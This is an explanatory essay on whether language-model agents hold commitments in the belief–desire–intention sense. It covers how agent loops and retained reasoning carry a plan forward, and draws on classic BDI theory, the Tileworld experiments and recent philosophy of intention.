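# Do language-model agents have commitments in the belief–desire–intention sense?

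## What is the question, and how does a language-model agent choose its next action?

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, a neural network that continues text, to decide what to do next, such as which file to open, which command to run or what to write to the user. Philosophers and computer scientists have long described agents, both human and artificial, in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). In that tradition, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning in the 1980s, an agent is committed to a plan if it adopts the plan, keeps to it, and reconsiders it only under certain conditions. It is unclear whether language-model agents have such commitments, because many of them can store a plan only in the text that the model reads before each step.

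Take a coding agent at work on the software of an online shop. Invoices sometimes come out one cent too high, and a developer asks the agent to fix the bug. The agent writes a plan:

1. Write a test that reproduces the wrong total.
2. Rewrite the function that rounds prices.
3. Run the full test suite.

The agent completes step one. The new test fails, as it should, but the output also shows that the amount is already a cent too high before it reaches the rounding function. The currency conversion code may be at fault. Step two now looks doubtful, but it could still be right because the rounding function could also have a bug.

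Is the agent committed to step two at this moment, or is it only producing text that fits a transcript that contains a plan?

Watching a single run will not settle which of the two descriptions is right. A committed agent would treat step two as settled unless something gave it a reason to reconsider, and the test output is arguably such a reason. It might therefore rewrite the function or turn to the currency code, but a program that merely continues transcripts might also do either. To tell the descriptions apart, it would help to know what the agent would have done with a different plan in the transcript, with no plan, or with a test result unrelated to rounding. Both descriptions may also be right, because producing fitting text may simply be how an agent of this sort is committed. That depends on how a written plan affects the steps after it, and so on how the agent chooses a step.

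### From tokens to actions

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The surrounding program picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The program repeats these steps to generate all of the model's output.

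Picking the token usually involves chance. In sampling, the program draws at random according to the probabilities, and a setting named temperature makes the draw more or less adventurous. (Under greedy decoding, the alternative, the program always takes the most probable token.) An action such as "open the file with the rounding function" is a string of tokens like any other. If *c* is the text so far and the command consists of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, its probability is

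P(*t*₁ | *c*) × P(*t*₂ | *c*, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *c*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁).

The same transcript can therefore lead to different actions. Suppose that after the failed test, the agent edits the rounding function in seven runs out of ten and inspects the currency code in the other three. A single run shows only one of these actions, and the agent looks equally resolute in either case.

The model's context window is the text it can draw on when it produces a token, including its own output. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. The newer Claude models have a window of a million tokens, which is ample for a three-step plan, but Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills. A plan from early in a long session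 may therefore have less influence on what the model does, even if it is still in the window.

Programmers turn a text generator into an agent by putting it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as running a test. If the model requests a tool call, the program makes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Researchers often label the parts of a cycle thought, action and observation. The model writes some reasoning (the thought), names an action, and gets back text about what happened (the observation). The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn,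 van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the program around the model a "harness".

In the example, the model's input after step one consists of the developer's request, the plan, the command that ran the test, the failing output, and any reasoning the harness has kept. The model produces the next tokens from all of this together. A simple loop has no separate component that compares step two with the test result and decides whether to keep that step. Any such comparison happens inside the model or in the reasoning text it writes.

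Codex has a tool named update_plan, through which the model submits a plan and an explanation. This is slightly more structured than a paragraph of prose, but the call enters the transcript like any other, and the tool's existence does not show that anything in the harness makes the agent follow the plan. It is a separate question whether such a list can serve as a plan store, meaning a data structure that holds adopted plans and their status apart from the process that proposes actions.

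### What lasts from one step to the next

Van Duijn and colleagues describe a language model as a function without memory that takes a prompt *p* and returns an answer *a*. Using the model does not change its parameters. If the first call produces *a* and the world returns an observation *o*, the second prompt consists of *p*, *a* and *o* in sequence, and the first call affects the second only through that prompt. Codex follows this pattern closely. According to Bolin, it resends the whole conversation with every request, so that no request relies on the server having stored an earlier one.

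The agent's environment also persists. The new test is a file on disk, so the agent could open it tomorrow in a new session with an empty transcript. It could also open a plan if it had saved one to a file.

The one other candidate for a memory is the key–value cache. For each token, at each layer of the network, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it uses the keys to work out how much weight to give each earlier token, then combines the values using those weights. As *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains, the program stores the keys and values of all past tokens so that the model need not recompute them. The keys and values can contain information that the text does not state, so the cache looks as if it could hold an unwritten plan.

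The cache, however, holds nothing that the model could not rebuild from the text. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, removed the cache from six small models, had them recompute everything, and got exactly the same 30 tokens under greedy decoding. The models had between 135 million and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial agents. The difference in size matters less than it might, because the result follows from the design. Keys and values are fixed functions of the network's internal state, which is itself a fixed function of the tokens. This does not rule out an unwritten plan in the cache, but the same model would form that plan again whenever it got the same text. The only trace that sampling leaves is the token it picked.

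The agent's next action therefore depends heavily on which text the harness keeps, and harnesses do not keep all of it. Many current models write private reasoning before they answer. In the example, this might be the passage where the model compared the rounding function with the currency code and chose the rounding function. The plan itself is only "rewrite the function that rounds prices".

What happens to that passage differs between providers and between models:

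- OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written around GPT-5.5, shows input and output tokens carrying over from one turn of a conversation to the next while the reasoning tokens drop out. Within a run of tool calls the advice is the opposite: developers should pass back all the reasoning since the user's last message.
- OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives much the same rule for the company's open-weight model. Reasoning goes once the model has issued a final answer, and stays while tool calls are under way.
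- Anthropic strips earlier reasoning on its older models. From Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards it keeps it by default.

Under the OpenAI rules, the agent in the example still has its reasoning when the test result comes in, because the test was a tool call in the middle of a turn. If the agent stops there to report and the developer replies "carry on", a new turn begins and the reasoning may be gone. If so, the plan's wording is unchanged, but the model computes different keys and values for it because the text before it no longer includes the reasoning that led to it.

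Something like this happened by accident in 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On March 26, Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn and left only the most recent block. Anthropic writes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that Claude kept working but had less and less "memory of why it had chosen" its actions. The transcript still showed what the agent had done, but by Anthropic's account this did not make up for the missing reasons. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. For most of that time Claude Code was also running at a lower default level of reasoning effort, so the complaints do not measure the effect of the bug alone.

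Newer arrangements make accidental loss of the reasoning less likely, though still possible. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains that developers receive the reasoning as encrypted blocks and send them back with each exchange. If a developer has altered the earlier conversation, the request fails on the affected models unless the developer has opted to drop the blocks and let the model answer without them. Anthropic notes that dropping blocks can make outputs considerably longer, presumably because the model has to redo the reasoning.

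Long sessions also lose information through compaction, in which the harness replaces a transcript nearing the window's limit with something shorter. Early versions of Codex had the model write a summary and continued from it. Bolin reports that the current version receives a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that is supposed to preserve the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation, though he does not specify what it contains. Compaction can keep a plan word for word, paraphrase it, or drop the note that step one is finished.

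### Belief, desire, intention, and the word "commitment"

A belief is something an agent takes to be true. The coding agent seems to have started out believing that the rounding function was at fault. Beliefs can be false, and evidence such as the test output should change them.

A desire is a state of affairs that the agent would like to bring about. Desires can conflict, as when the agent wants to fix the bug quickly but also to change as little code as possible. An agent can have a desire without having decided what to do about it.

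An intention is a settled plan or aim that guides later action and reasoning. If the agent intends to rewrite the rounding function, it has already decided to do so and can work out how. The intentions that matter here are about future actions, such as step two of a plan when the agent is still on step one.

In older agent software, "belief", "desire" and "intention" referred to identifiable parts of the program. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast agents whose programmers wrote beliefs, goals and plans explicitly into the software with language-model agents, whose behaviour comes largely from what the model learned in training. In their example, a prompt contains the news that Google has a new chief executive. No database entry changes, and the news affects the model's output only while it stays in the context. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes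 language-model agents that record their beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary language and call on a model to form a plan from them. The BDI terms are easy to apply to these agents, but a file named "plans" does not necessarily function as an intention.

"Commitment" causes more confusion, because people use it to mean quite different things. In the BDI sense, it is an agent's persistence with an intention until some condition for dropping it is met. If the coding agent is committed to step two in this sense, it will not drop the step because of a passing distraction, but it might if it finds good evidence that the rounding function is sound.

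Unlike a private plan, which an agent can drop without asking anyone, a promise is owed to another party. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, build on work in which one party, the debtor, owes another, the creditor, an action within some period unless released from it. If the agent had told the developer "I'll rewrite the rounding function today", it would owe her that rewrite even if it found a better plan, unless she released it. Promises can also fail for reasons unrelated to persistence. Tang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that writes "I will remind you tomorrow" cannot keep its word if nothing will run it again before the user's next message.

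Some researchers use "commitment" for the point at which a model's answer stops changing. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a small grid world and interrupted its reasoning at many points to see which of four moves it would choose if forced. They define "action commitment" as the earliest point after which the preferred move stays the same for the rest of the reasoning. The median commitment point was about halfway through. For the coding agent, it would be the point in its reasoning about the failed test after which "edit the rounding function" remains the preferred action. This measure describes how a single decision forms. The grid-world model did not see its earlier moves when it chose the next one, so it had no plan from an earlier step to keep or drop.

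## How did the belief–desire–intention tradition define and build commitment?

Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) is about plans that an agent carries forward in time, which the grid-world model lacked. Most later BDI work on commitment starts from that book.

### Why plan ahead?

Bratman began with a puzzle about what deciding in advance is good for. Suppose a developer decides on Monday to rewrite a function on Friday. Her decision cannot directly make her act on Friday. If it were irrevocable, it would be irrational, because by Friday she may have learned that the rewrite is a mistake. But if she is going to think the whole question through again on Friday, she wasted her time on Monday.

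His answer starts from the fact that people have too little time to work out the best thing to do at every moment, and often have to act when it is hard to think carefully. Someone who decides in advance can think when it suits her and rely on the result later. Plans also make coordination possible. If the developer has settled on Friday, she can schedule the release for the following week, and a colleague who knows about the plan can stay out of that file until then. She would lose both benefits if she treated the question as open all week, but she can have them without sticking to the plan in all circumstances.

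Bratman held that intentions, unlike desires, control conduct. If the coding agent intends to rewrite the rounding function, then when the time comes it does so, other things being equal, without weighing its desires again. He also held that intentions have a certain inertia, meaning that an agent does not reopen the question without some reason to. Until the agent acts, the intention shapes its reasoning. The agent has to work out how to do the rewrite, and it rules out incompatible options, such as assuring another team that the file will stay unchanged this week.

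To play this role, intentions must meet standards that desires do not. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) state two in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. Consistency requires that the agent could carry out all its plans together in a world where its beliefs are true. Means–end coherence requires the agent to fill in its plans over time with as many subplans as it believes it needs. For example, someone who intends to read a certain book today must eventually choose between the library and the bookshop, while someone who would merely like to read it need not.

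Plans should also be partial, because the world may change before the details matter. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, an agent plans to spend all her cash at lunch and to buy a book afterwards. These plans are consistent while she has not decided how to pay for the book, because she could use a credit card. They become inconsistent if she fills in the second plan by deciding to pay cash.

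### The filter and its override

Bratman wrote the 1988 paper with David Israel and Martha Pollack, who worked in artificial intelligence. It turns his account into a design for an artificial agent, the Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture (IRMA). The agent's adopted plans are stored separately from its plan library, which holds recipes, or beliefs about what actions would bring about what effects. An agent can know a recipe for rewriting a rounding function without intending to use it.

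A means–end reasoner proposes options for filling in the plans the agent has already adopted, and an opportunity analyser proposes options in response to changes in the environment. A compatibility filter then checks every option against the adopted plans. The agent deliberates over the compatible options, weighing them against each other, and adds the one it chooses to its store of intentions.

The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation, since its purpose is to save the agent from deliberating. Bratman and colleagues suggest, for example, checking only whether two actions overlap in time and place. A check this crude will make mistakes. It may be "leaky" and let through incompatible options, or "clogged" and block compatible ones.

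With only this filter, the agent could never take up an option that conflicted with its plans, however good the option was. The design therefore includes a filter override, a set of conditions under which the agent considers an incompatible option anyway. If an option meets one of these conditions, the agent reconsiders the conflicting intention and weighs it against the new option. It may well decide to keep the intention after reconsidering it.

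In the invoice example, the failing test gives the agent a reason to check the currency code instead of going ahead with step two, rewriting the rounding function. An agent whose override covers evidence that the fault lies elsewhere would stop to reconsider step two. If its override covered only obstacles such as a missing file, it would carry on with the rewrite. Both agents are committed to step two, but they differ in what would make them reconsider it.

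Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an incompatible option triggers the override and bold when it does not. They illustrate both with a robot named Rosie, which repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a terminal's blank display by replacing the picture tube and brings a new tube along. What happens next varies across six scenarios:

| What Rosie finds on arrival | Does Rosie reconsider? | Does that pay? |
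|---|---|---|
| Someone had turned the contrast off | Yes, and turns it up instead | Yes, because this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes, and repairs it | No, because the comparison took longer than it was worth |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes, and replaces it as planned | No, because nothing changed |
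| There is a spare tube on site, of a worse type | No | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing the two would be easy | No | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing the two would crowd out important work | No | Yes |

In the last scenario, Rosie is still right to install the inferior tube, because the benefit of the better one would not have justified the effort of thinking about it. An observer who compares only the two tubes could therefore mistake a reasonable commitment for an error.

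Ideally, Rosie would reconsider exactly when doing so would lead to a better choice. Bratman and colleagues point out that this is impossible, and that such an agent could skip deliberation and take the new option, since it would deliberate only when deliberation was going to favour that option. A designer can only choose a policy that works well overall. When picture tubes are expensive, it makes sense for Rosie to reconsider whenever a cheaper repair comes up, even though this will sometimes waste time. If the tubes are much alike, she should ignore the spares, even though she will occasionally miss a better one.

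It is less clear whether a good habit of reconsideration justifies each decision that comes from it. One could judge such habits by their long-run results and call a decision rational if it comes from a good one. Bratman later argued for a restricted version of this view for reflective human planners, in which the habit can justify not deliberating but does not determine what they should decide once they have started. He conjectured that the unrestricted version might be better suited to designing artificial planners.

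The 1988 design also covers what happens after an agent gives up a plan it can no longer carry out. If the plan was a means to something the agent still intends, the agent looks for another means, because means–end coherence requires it to fill the gap in the larger plan. Otherwise, the desire behind the abandoned plan may still lead to a new one when an opportunity arises. Bratman and colleagues leave open how the agent should check its plans against its changing beliefs.

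### Persistent goals

*Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) uses formal logic to define how good a reason an agent needs before it may drop an intention. It introduces the problem with a story about a household robot named Willie.

Willie, a robot, agrees to bring its owner a beer but has not brought one twenty minutes later. It explains that it had intended to get the beer but then decided to do something else, so the owner returns it to the manufacturer. The repaired Willie is more reliable but too rigid. When the owner learns which brand is coming and cancels the request, Willie brings the beer anyway. After another repair, the owner asks for the last beer in the house. Willie picks up the bottle, deliberately smashes it and leaves. It was designed to drop a commitment once fulfilling it became impossible, and smashing the last bottle met that condition.

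The central notion in Cohen and Levesque's theory is the persistent goal. For an agent *x* and a state of affairs *p*, the definition runs:

P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) = GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*))

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and □¬*p* means that *p* will never be true. The agent has the goal that *p* should come true later and believes that *p* is not true yet. Before dropping the goal, it must come to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be. To intend an action is, roughly, to have a persistent goal of doing it while believing that one is about to do it, so doing it by accident would not fulfil the intention.

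The first Willie fails this definition because it dropped the goal of bringing a beer without believing that the beer had arrived or that it never could. The second Willie satisfies the definition, so it isn't allowed to stop when the owner cancels, because the beer is still undelivered and still deliverable.

Cohen and Levesque therefore allow a goal to depend on a further condition *q*. The agent may then drop the goal in a third case, BEL(*x*, ¬*q*), when it comes to believe that *q* is false. For Willie, *q* could be "the owner wants the beer". The robot would then stop when the owner cancelled the request, but it still could not stop merely because it preferred to do something else.

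This escape condition is useful but hard to police, because *q* can be anything. If *q* is "nothing more appealing has come up", even the first Willie counts as committed. Anyone testing an agent for commitment therefore needs to know *q* before the agent gives up, because afterwards they can nearly always find a condition that excuses what it did.

The third Willie is only an apparent counterexample. It did believe that the beer had become impossible, but it would have had to smash the bottle while it still had the goal, which another part of the theory prevents. Cohen and Levesque represent beliefs and goals as sets of possible futures, and they require every future the agent chooses to be one it believes possible. As long as Willie has the goal, the beer arrives in every future it chooses. Willie also believes that if it smashes the last bottle, no beer will ever arrive, so none of its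 chosen futures can contain the smashing. It could still drop the bottle by accident, and that would release it from the goal.

Cohen and Levesque present the definition as capturing the roles Bratman gave to intentions. An agent with a persistent goal has a reason to look for means, screen out conflicting goals, and track whether its attempts succeed. If Willie finds the refrigerator door stuck, it should try again, because it has not yet delivered the beer and delivery is still possible.

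### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treated intention as a basic attitude alongside beliefs and goals, rather than defining it in terms of them as Cohen and Levesque had. This let them compare agents that have the same kind of intention but different rules for giving it up.

They picture the future as a tree whose branches are the courses that events could take. Something is inevitable if it holds on every branch from the present moment and optional if it holds on at least one. Writing ◇φ for "φ is true eventually", ⊃ for "implies" and U for "until", all their commitment strategies have the same form:

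INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) ⊃ inevitable [INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U *C*]

An agent that intends φ to come about thus goes on intending it until condition *C* holds. The strategies differ only in *C*:

| Strategy | Condition *C* | The agent keeps the intention until |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | it believes it has achieved φ |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) | it believes it has achieved φ, or no longer believes φ is achievable |
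| Open-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) | it believes it has achieved φ, or φ is no longer one of its goals |

Suppose the developer tells the coding agent to forget about the invoices because the company is about to replace the whole system. A blind agent would keep fixing the bug. A single-minded agent would too, because the bug is still fixable. An open-minded agent could stop if the developer's message changed its goals.

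The failing test is a harder case because the answer depends on what φ is. Rao and Georgeff allow commitment both to actions and to outcomes. If φ is "the rounding function has been rewritten", the test result gives a single-minded agent no grounds to stop, because it can still rewrite the function, even if doing so is useless. If φ is "the invoice total is correct", the agent can drop the rewrite and look at the currency code without weakening its commitment. Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. It would give up the repair if nobody wanted it any more, but once it had chosen the rewrite as its means, it would not reconsider that choice. This would work poorly for debugging, where the first guess about the cause is often wrong.

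Rao and Georgeff say that Cohen and Levesque's agent, which drops a goal only when it believes the goal is achieved or unachievable, corresponds to their own single-minded agent with true beliefs. With an extra escape condition, it corresponds to their open-minded agent. The match is inexact because Cohen and Levesque's agent must believe that its goal *p* will never be true before giving it up as unachievable, while the single-minded agent need only stop believing that its goal φ is achievable. Doubt would therefore be enough to release the single-minded agent but not Cohen and Levesque's.

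The word "until" is also weaker here than in ordinary English, because Rao and Georgeff let it cover cases in which *C* never occurs and the agent keeps its intention for ever. They rule these cases out with a separate axiom against endless postponement, which requires every intention to end at some point. It follows that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded, but this belief may be false. To prove that the agent actually succeeds, Rao and Georgeff have to assume that its beliefs are true, and they concede that real agents often cannot meet this assumption.

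Both theories also have to distinguish what an agent intends from what it merely expects. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled may be certain that it will hurt, but she does not intend the pain. If the dentist found a painless method, she would not try to cause the pain some other way. In Rao and Georgeff's theory, an agent can intend an action without intending its side effect, even when it believes that the two always go together. Rao and Georgeff criticise Cohen and Levesque's requirement that an agent believe all its chosen futures are possible, because this requirement makes the agent adopt as a goal anything it believes is inevitable.

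These conditions specify when an agent may drop an intention, but not when it should stop to check whether they hold. The logic ignores the time and computation that checking takes, but in a working program someone has to decide how often the agent checks. Rao and Georgeff offer their strategies as groundwork for a theory of reconsideration.

### The control loop

Textbooks usually divide a BDI program's practical reasoning into two activities, which lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) call deliberation and means–ends reasoning. In deliberation, the agent decides what state of affairs to bring about, and the output is intentions. In means–ends reasoning, it decides how to bring that state about, and the output is plans. The loop below is condensed from one in Michael Wooldridge's textbooks. B, D and I stand for the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, and π is its current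 plan, a list of steps.

```
 1  B := initial beliefs;  I := initial intentions
 2  repeat forever:
 3      observe the world and update B
 4      D := options(B, I)
 5      I := filter(B, D, I)
 6      π := plan(B, I)
 7      while π has steps left, and I is neither achieved
              nor impossible according to B:
 8          carry out the first step of π and remove it from π
 9          observe the world and update B
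10          if reconsider(I, B):
11              D := options(B, I);  I := filter(B, D, I)
12          if π no longer suits I and B:
13              π := plan(B, I)
```

Line 1 sets up the variable I, which stores the agent's intention. If the coding agent were built this way, it would read the developer's report and update its beliefs on line 3. On line 4 it would generate options, such as fixing the total or asking for more examples. Line 5 picks among them and stores the result in I. (The name "filter" is confusing here, because this function both screens options and chooses among them, while the filter in IRMA only screens.) Suppose I is now "make the invoice total correct". On line 6 the agent forms a plan to write a test, rewrite the rounding function and run the full suite.

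Line 7 opens an inner loop for carrying out the plan. The agent leaves the loop if it believes that it has achieved the intention or cannot achieve it, which are the exit conditions of single-minded commitment. It also leaves when the plan has no steps left, and then it deliberates again. On line 8 it writes and runs the test, and on line 9 it adds the failing output to its beliefs.

At line 10, the agent calls the function `reconsider` to decide whether to reconsider its intentions. If the function returns yes, the agent runs line 11, which takes a lot of computation because the agent generates options and chooses among them again, and its intentions may change. If the function returns no, I stays unchanged. An agent whose function always returns yes is cautious, and one whose function always returns no is bold. A more discriminating function is worth running only if it takes less computation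 than line 11.

Lines 12 and 13 let the agent change its plan while keeping its intention. After the failing test, the agent can keep "make the invoice total correct" and replace the step about the rounding function with one about the currency code. For Bratman, the agent also intended to rewrite the function, as part of the larger plan, so a change on line 13 can also be a reconsideration. In the loop, this depends on whether the programmer put step two in I or only in π.

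Whatever the programmer chose, an observer can inspect I before and after the test and see whether line 11 ran. The simple language-model loop doesn't allow this because it keeps everything in one transcript.

Implemented BDI systems kept this separation but did not always follow the textbook rules. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs, desires and intentions as the informational, motivational and deliberative states of a system, and stress their value when an agent has limited resources for deliberation. The Procedural Reasoning System, an early program from Georgeff's group, stored beliefs, goals, a library of plans and an "intention structure" containing the plans it had chosen to execute. Bratman and colleagues cite it as a system that acts on plans before filling in all the details. AgentSpeak, a later programming language for BDI agents, lets an agent drop a whole intention when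 one of its steps fails, even if another plan could still reach the goal. This is weaker than single-minded commitment, so a program can store plans and still drop its intentions easily.

### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

How often an agent should reconsider is partly an empirical question. To study it, Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced the Tileworld in 1990, a simulated grid with tiles, holes and obstacles. An agent scores points by moving tiles into holes. Objects appear and disappear while the agent works, so a hole may vanish before the agent gets there, or a better one may open up nearby.

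David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared bold and cautious agents in a simplified Tileworld in 1991. The 1988 paper had used these words to describe single decisions, but Kinny and Georgeff applied them to fixed policies. Their most cautious agent replanned after every step, the boldest carried out its whole plan before replanning, and others fell in between. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score available in that run.

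Bold agents did better when holes came and went slowly, because cautious agents spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed fast, cautious agents could do better, since they noticed when a target hole had gone or a better one had appeared. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that stuck to their plans but replanned if the target hole disappeared. These agents did better than purely bold ones, and they resemble Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent more than their blind one.

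Pollack repeated and extended this work in a richer version of the Tileworld, described in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. In the original, the agent had little to deliberate about, because every goal was to fill a hole and every way of filling a given hole earned the same score. In the new version, tiles and holes had shapes, and matching them earned extra points. The agent could carry several tiles at once but burned more fuel if it did, and it had to refuel at a filling station. It could also stockpile tiles. The agent therefore had competing goals, and better and worse ways to achieve each of them.

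The main experiment crossed 14 levels of commitment with 11 rates of change. At the highest level of commitment, the agent seldom reconsidered its options before completing its current plan, and at the lowest, it interrupted itself to assess every change it perceived. Pollack ran 51 trials for each of the 154 combinations. Each trial lasted 80,000 simulation ticks, where one tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance.

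More committed agents tended to score higher. The gap between the most and least committed was not enormous, but it was statistically significant at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest. In the slowest world, agents sometimes completed every task, and scores varied so much from trial to trial that the difference was not significant. In the fastest world, both the most and least committed agents did badly.

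The advantage of commitment grew as the world sped up, reached a peak and then shrank. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them, so ignoring them saves little. As the world speeds up, more options appear and there is less time to consider them, so filtering helps more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so each opportunity it misses by sticking to its plan is a greater loss. Commitment still never did worse than constant reconsideration within the range Pollack tested, whereas Kinny and Georgeff had found conditions in which frequent reconsideration did better. The two experiments used different versions of the Tileworld and somewhat different kinds of filtering, so it is hard to say which difference was responsible. It is safer to conclude that the value of commitment depends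 on how fast the world changes and how long it takes to think.

If no reconsideration policy is best everywhere, an agent might do better to set its own. Around 2000, Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge tested reconsideration policies in worlds that varied in how fast they changed, how much the agent could see and how reliably its actions worked. They then built an agent that decided during the run whether to reconsider. Following Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who had treated deliberation as one more action to weigh, the agent deliberated when it estimated that a better choice would be worth more than the time lost. In Schut and Wooldridge's tests, such an agent could outperform agents whose programmers had fixed the level of commitment in advance. Bratman and colleagues had suggested something similar in 1988, an agent that could adjust its own override after noticing too much fruitless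 deliberation or too many missed opportunities.

The Tileworld made these comparisons possible because experimenters could change how readily the agent reconsidered without changing its other abilities, set how fast the world changed, and repeat a run many times. Thinking and moving also used the same clock, so wasted deliberation directly lowered the agent's score. Pollack acknowledges that this control made the Tileworld less realistic. Whether the results carry over to language models is a separate question.

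The experimenters had also written commitment into their agents' programs and could read its level from a setting, so they could measure how much it helped without first testing whether the agents were committed. A language-model agent usually has no such setting, so researchers must establish that it has any commitment before measuring how much that commitment helps.

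## What would a language model need in order to have an intention?

Whether a language-model agent has any commitment depends partly on what an intention is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some think an intention is an internal state with a certain content and a certain effect on behaviour. They would look for such a state inside the model to find out whether the coding agent intends to rewrite the rounding function. Others think an agent has an intention if assuming that it does is the best way to predict its behaviour, whatever goes on inside it.

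An agent can meet one standard without meeting the other. It might behave exactly as if it intended to carry out step two even though no single state inside the model represents that step. A model might also contain a state that represents step two but has little influence on what the agent does.

### Representations and dispositions to act

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They split this into two questions: whether a model has internal representations of the world, and whether it has robust dispositions to act.

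Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions for representation, taken from rival philosophical theories. Internal states must carry information about the world, affect the system's behaviour and support familiar kinds of reasoning. Their structure must also mirror the structure of what they represent, and they must come from a selective process such as evolution or training. One of the main examples is a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. From its internal activity, the researchers could tell whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

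Even so, a model can represent an Othello board, or the software of an online shop, without intending to do anything about it. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on dispositions to act suggestive but inconclusive. Coding agents are among their best cases, because these agents break a goal into subgoals, try again when a plan fails, and often write a bullet-point plan and then follow it. But the agent's goals come from a user's prompt, and each session starts afresh. Training, system prompts and user instructions all shape what the agent does, and they may not give it a coherent set of goals. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is that a small change in a prompt's wording can make a model behave very differently.

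Some of these doubts matter less for commitment than others. Willie, the robot in Cohen and Levesque's story, also got its goals from someone else but was still committed to them. An agent that starts each session afresh cannot have long-lived intentions, but the plan to fix the invoices only has to last one session. Instability is harder to dismiss. If the agent would have abandoned step two had the developer written "please fix this" instead of "fix this", then it was not keeping to the step for any good reason.

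Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies. The first is that each session may create a separate agent with its own goals, so that differences between sessions are differences between agents. This would not account for drift within a session. The second is that all the varied behaviour may serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. That would give the agent a stable desire, but it could still change its plans from one moment to the next.

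In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Goldstein and Levinstein wrote that a model with representations and dispositions to act would have a folk psychology, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions people ordinarily use to explain one another. In the introduction to the 2026 version, they omit this claim and say only that a model needs the dispositions. The weaker claim is safer for intentions, because even the least committed agents in Pollack's Tileworld represented their surroundings and acted on them.

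### Williams's five features of intention

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, looks for intentions more directly in his preprint *Intention-like representations in language models?* In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he calls beliefs descriptive and intentions directive. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge should change that belief on finding the fridge empty, whereas someone who intends to put beer in the fridge should add some.

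Desires are directive too, so a state needs more than that to be an intention. Williams therefore draws five features of intention from the philosophical literature, relying heavily on Bratman, and compares them with two kinds of internal state that researchers have found in language models. A function vector represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. If researchers insert that vector while a model is processing the word "common", the model answers "rare". An output feature makes the model more likely to produce a particular output. For example, when Anthropic's model Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, a feature for "rabbit" became active before the model began the line that ended in that word.

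| Feature | What it requires | How the two candidates do |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state works to bring about what it represents | Some evidence, with complications |
| Distality | Intentions can concern the near or the distant future | Fairly well, though only over short stretches of text |
| Abstraction | Intentions can leave details open | Fairly well |
| Commitment | The state settles on one option and resists reconsideration | Worst of the five |
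| Planning | The state prompts a search for means and constrains other intentions | Fairly well, mainly for output features |

Some philosophers think that a state is directive only if directing behaviour is its function, and that its function depends on how it arose. Pumping blood is the heart's function, for example, because evolution favoured hearts for doing so. A model trained only to predict existing text does not act on its predictions during training, so any power its internal states have to direct output may be a side effect. The case for directive states is stronger when developers have also trained the model on its own output.

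It is also unclear why a directive state should count as a representation, since a light switch directs a lamp without representing anything. Ward (2026) argues that directive representations help explain how a system reaches a particular outcome under varying conditions. By this standard, a state that represented step two should help explain how the coding agent rewrote the rounding function even after a colleague moved it to another file.

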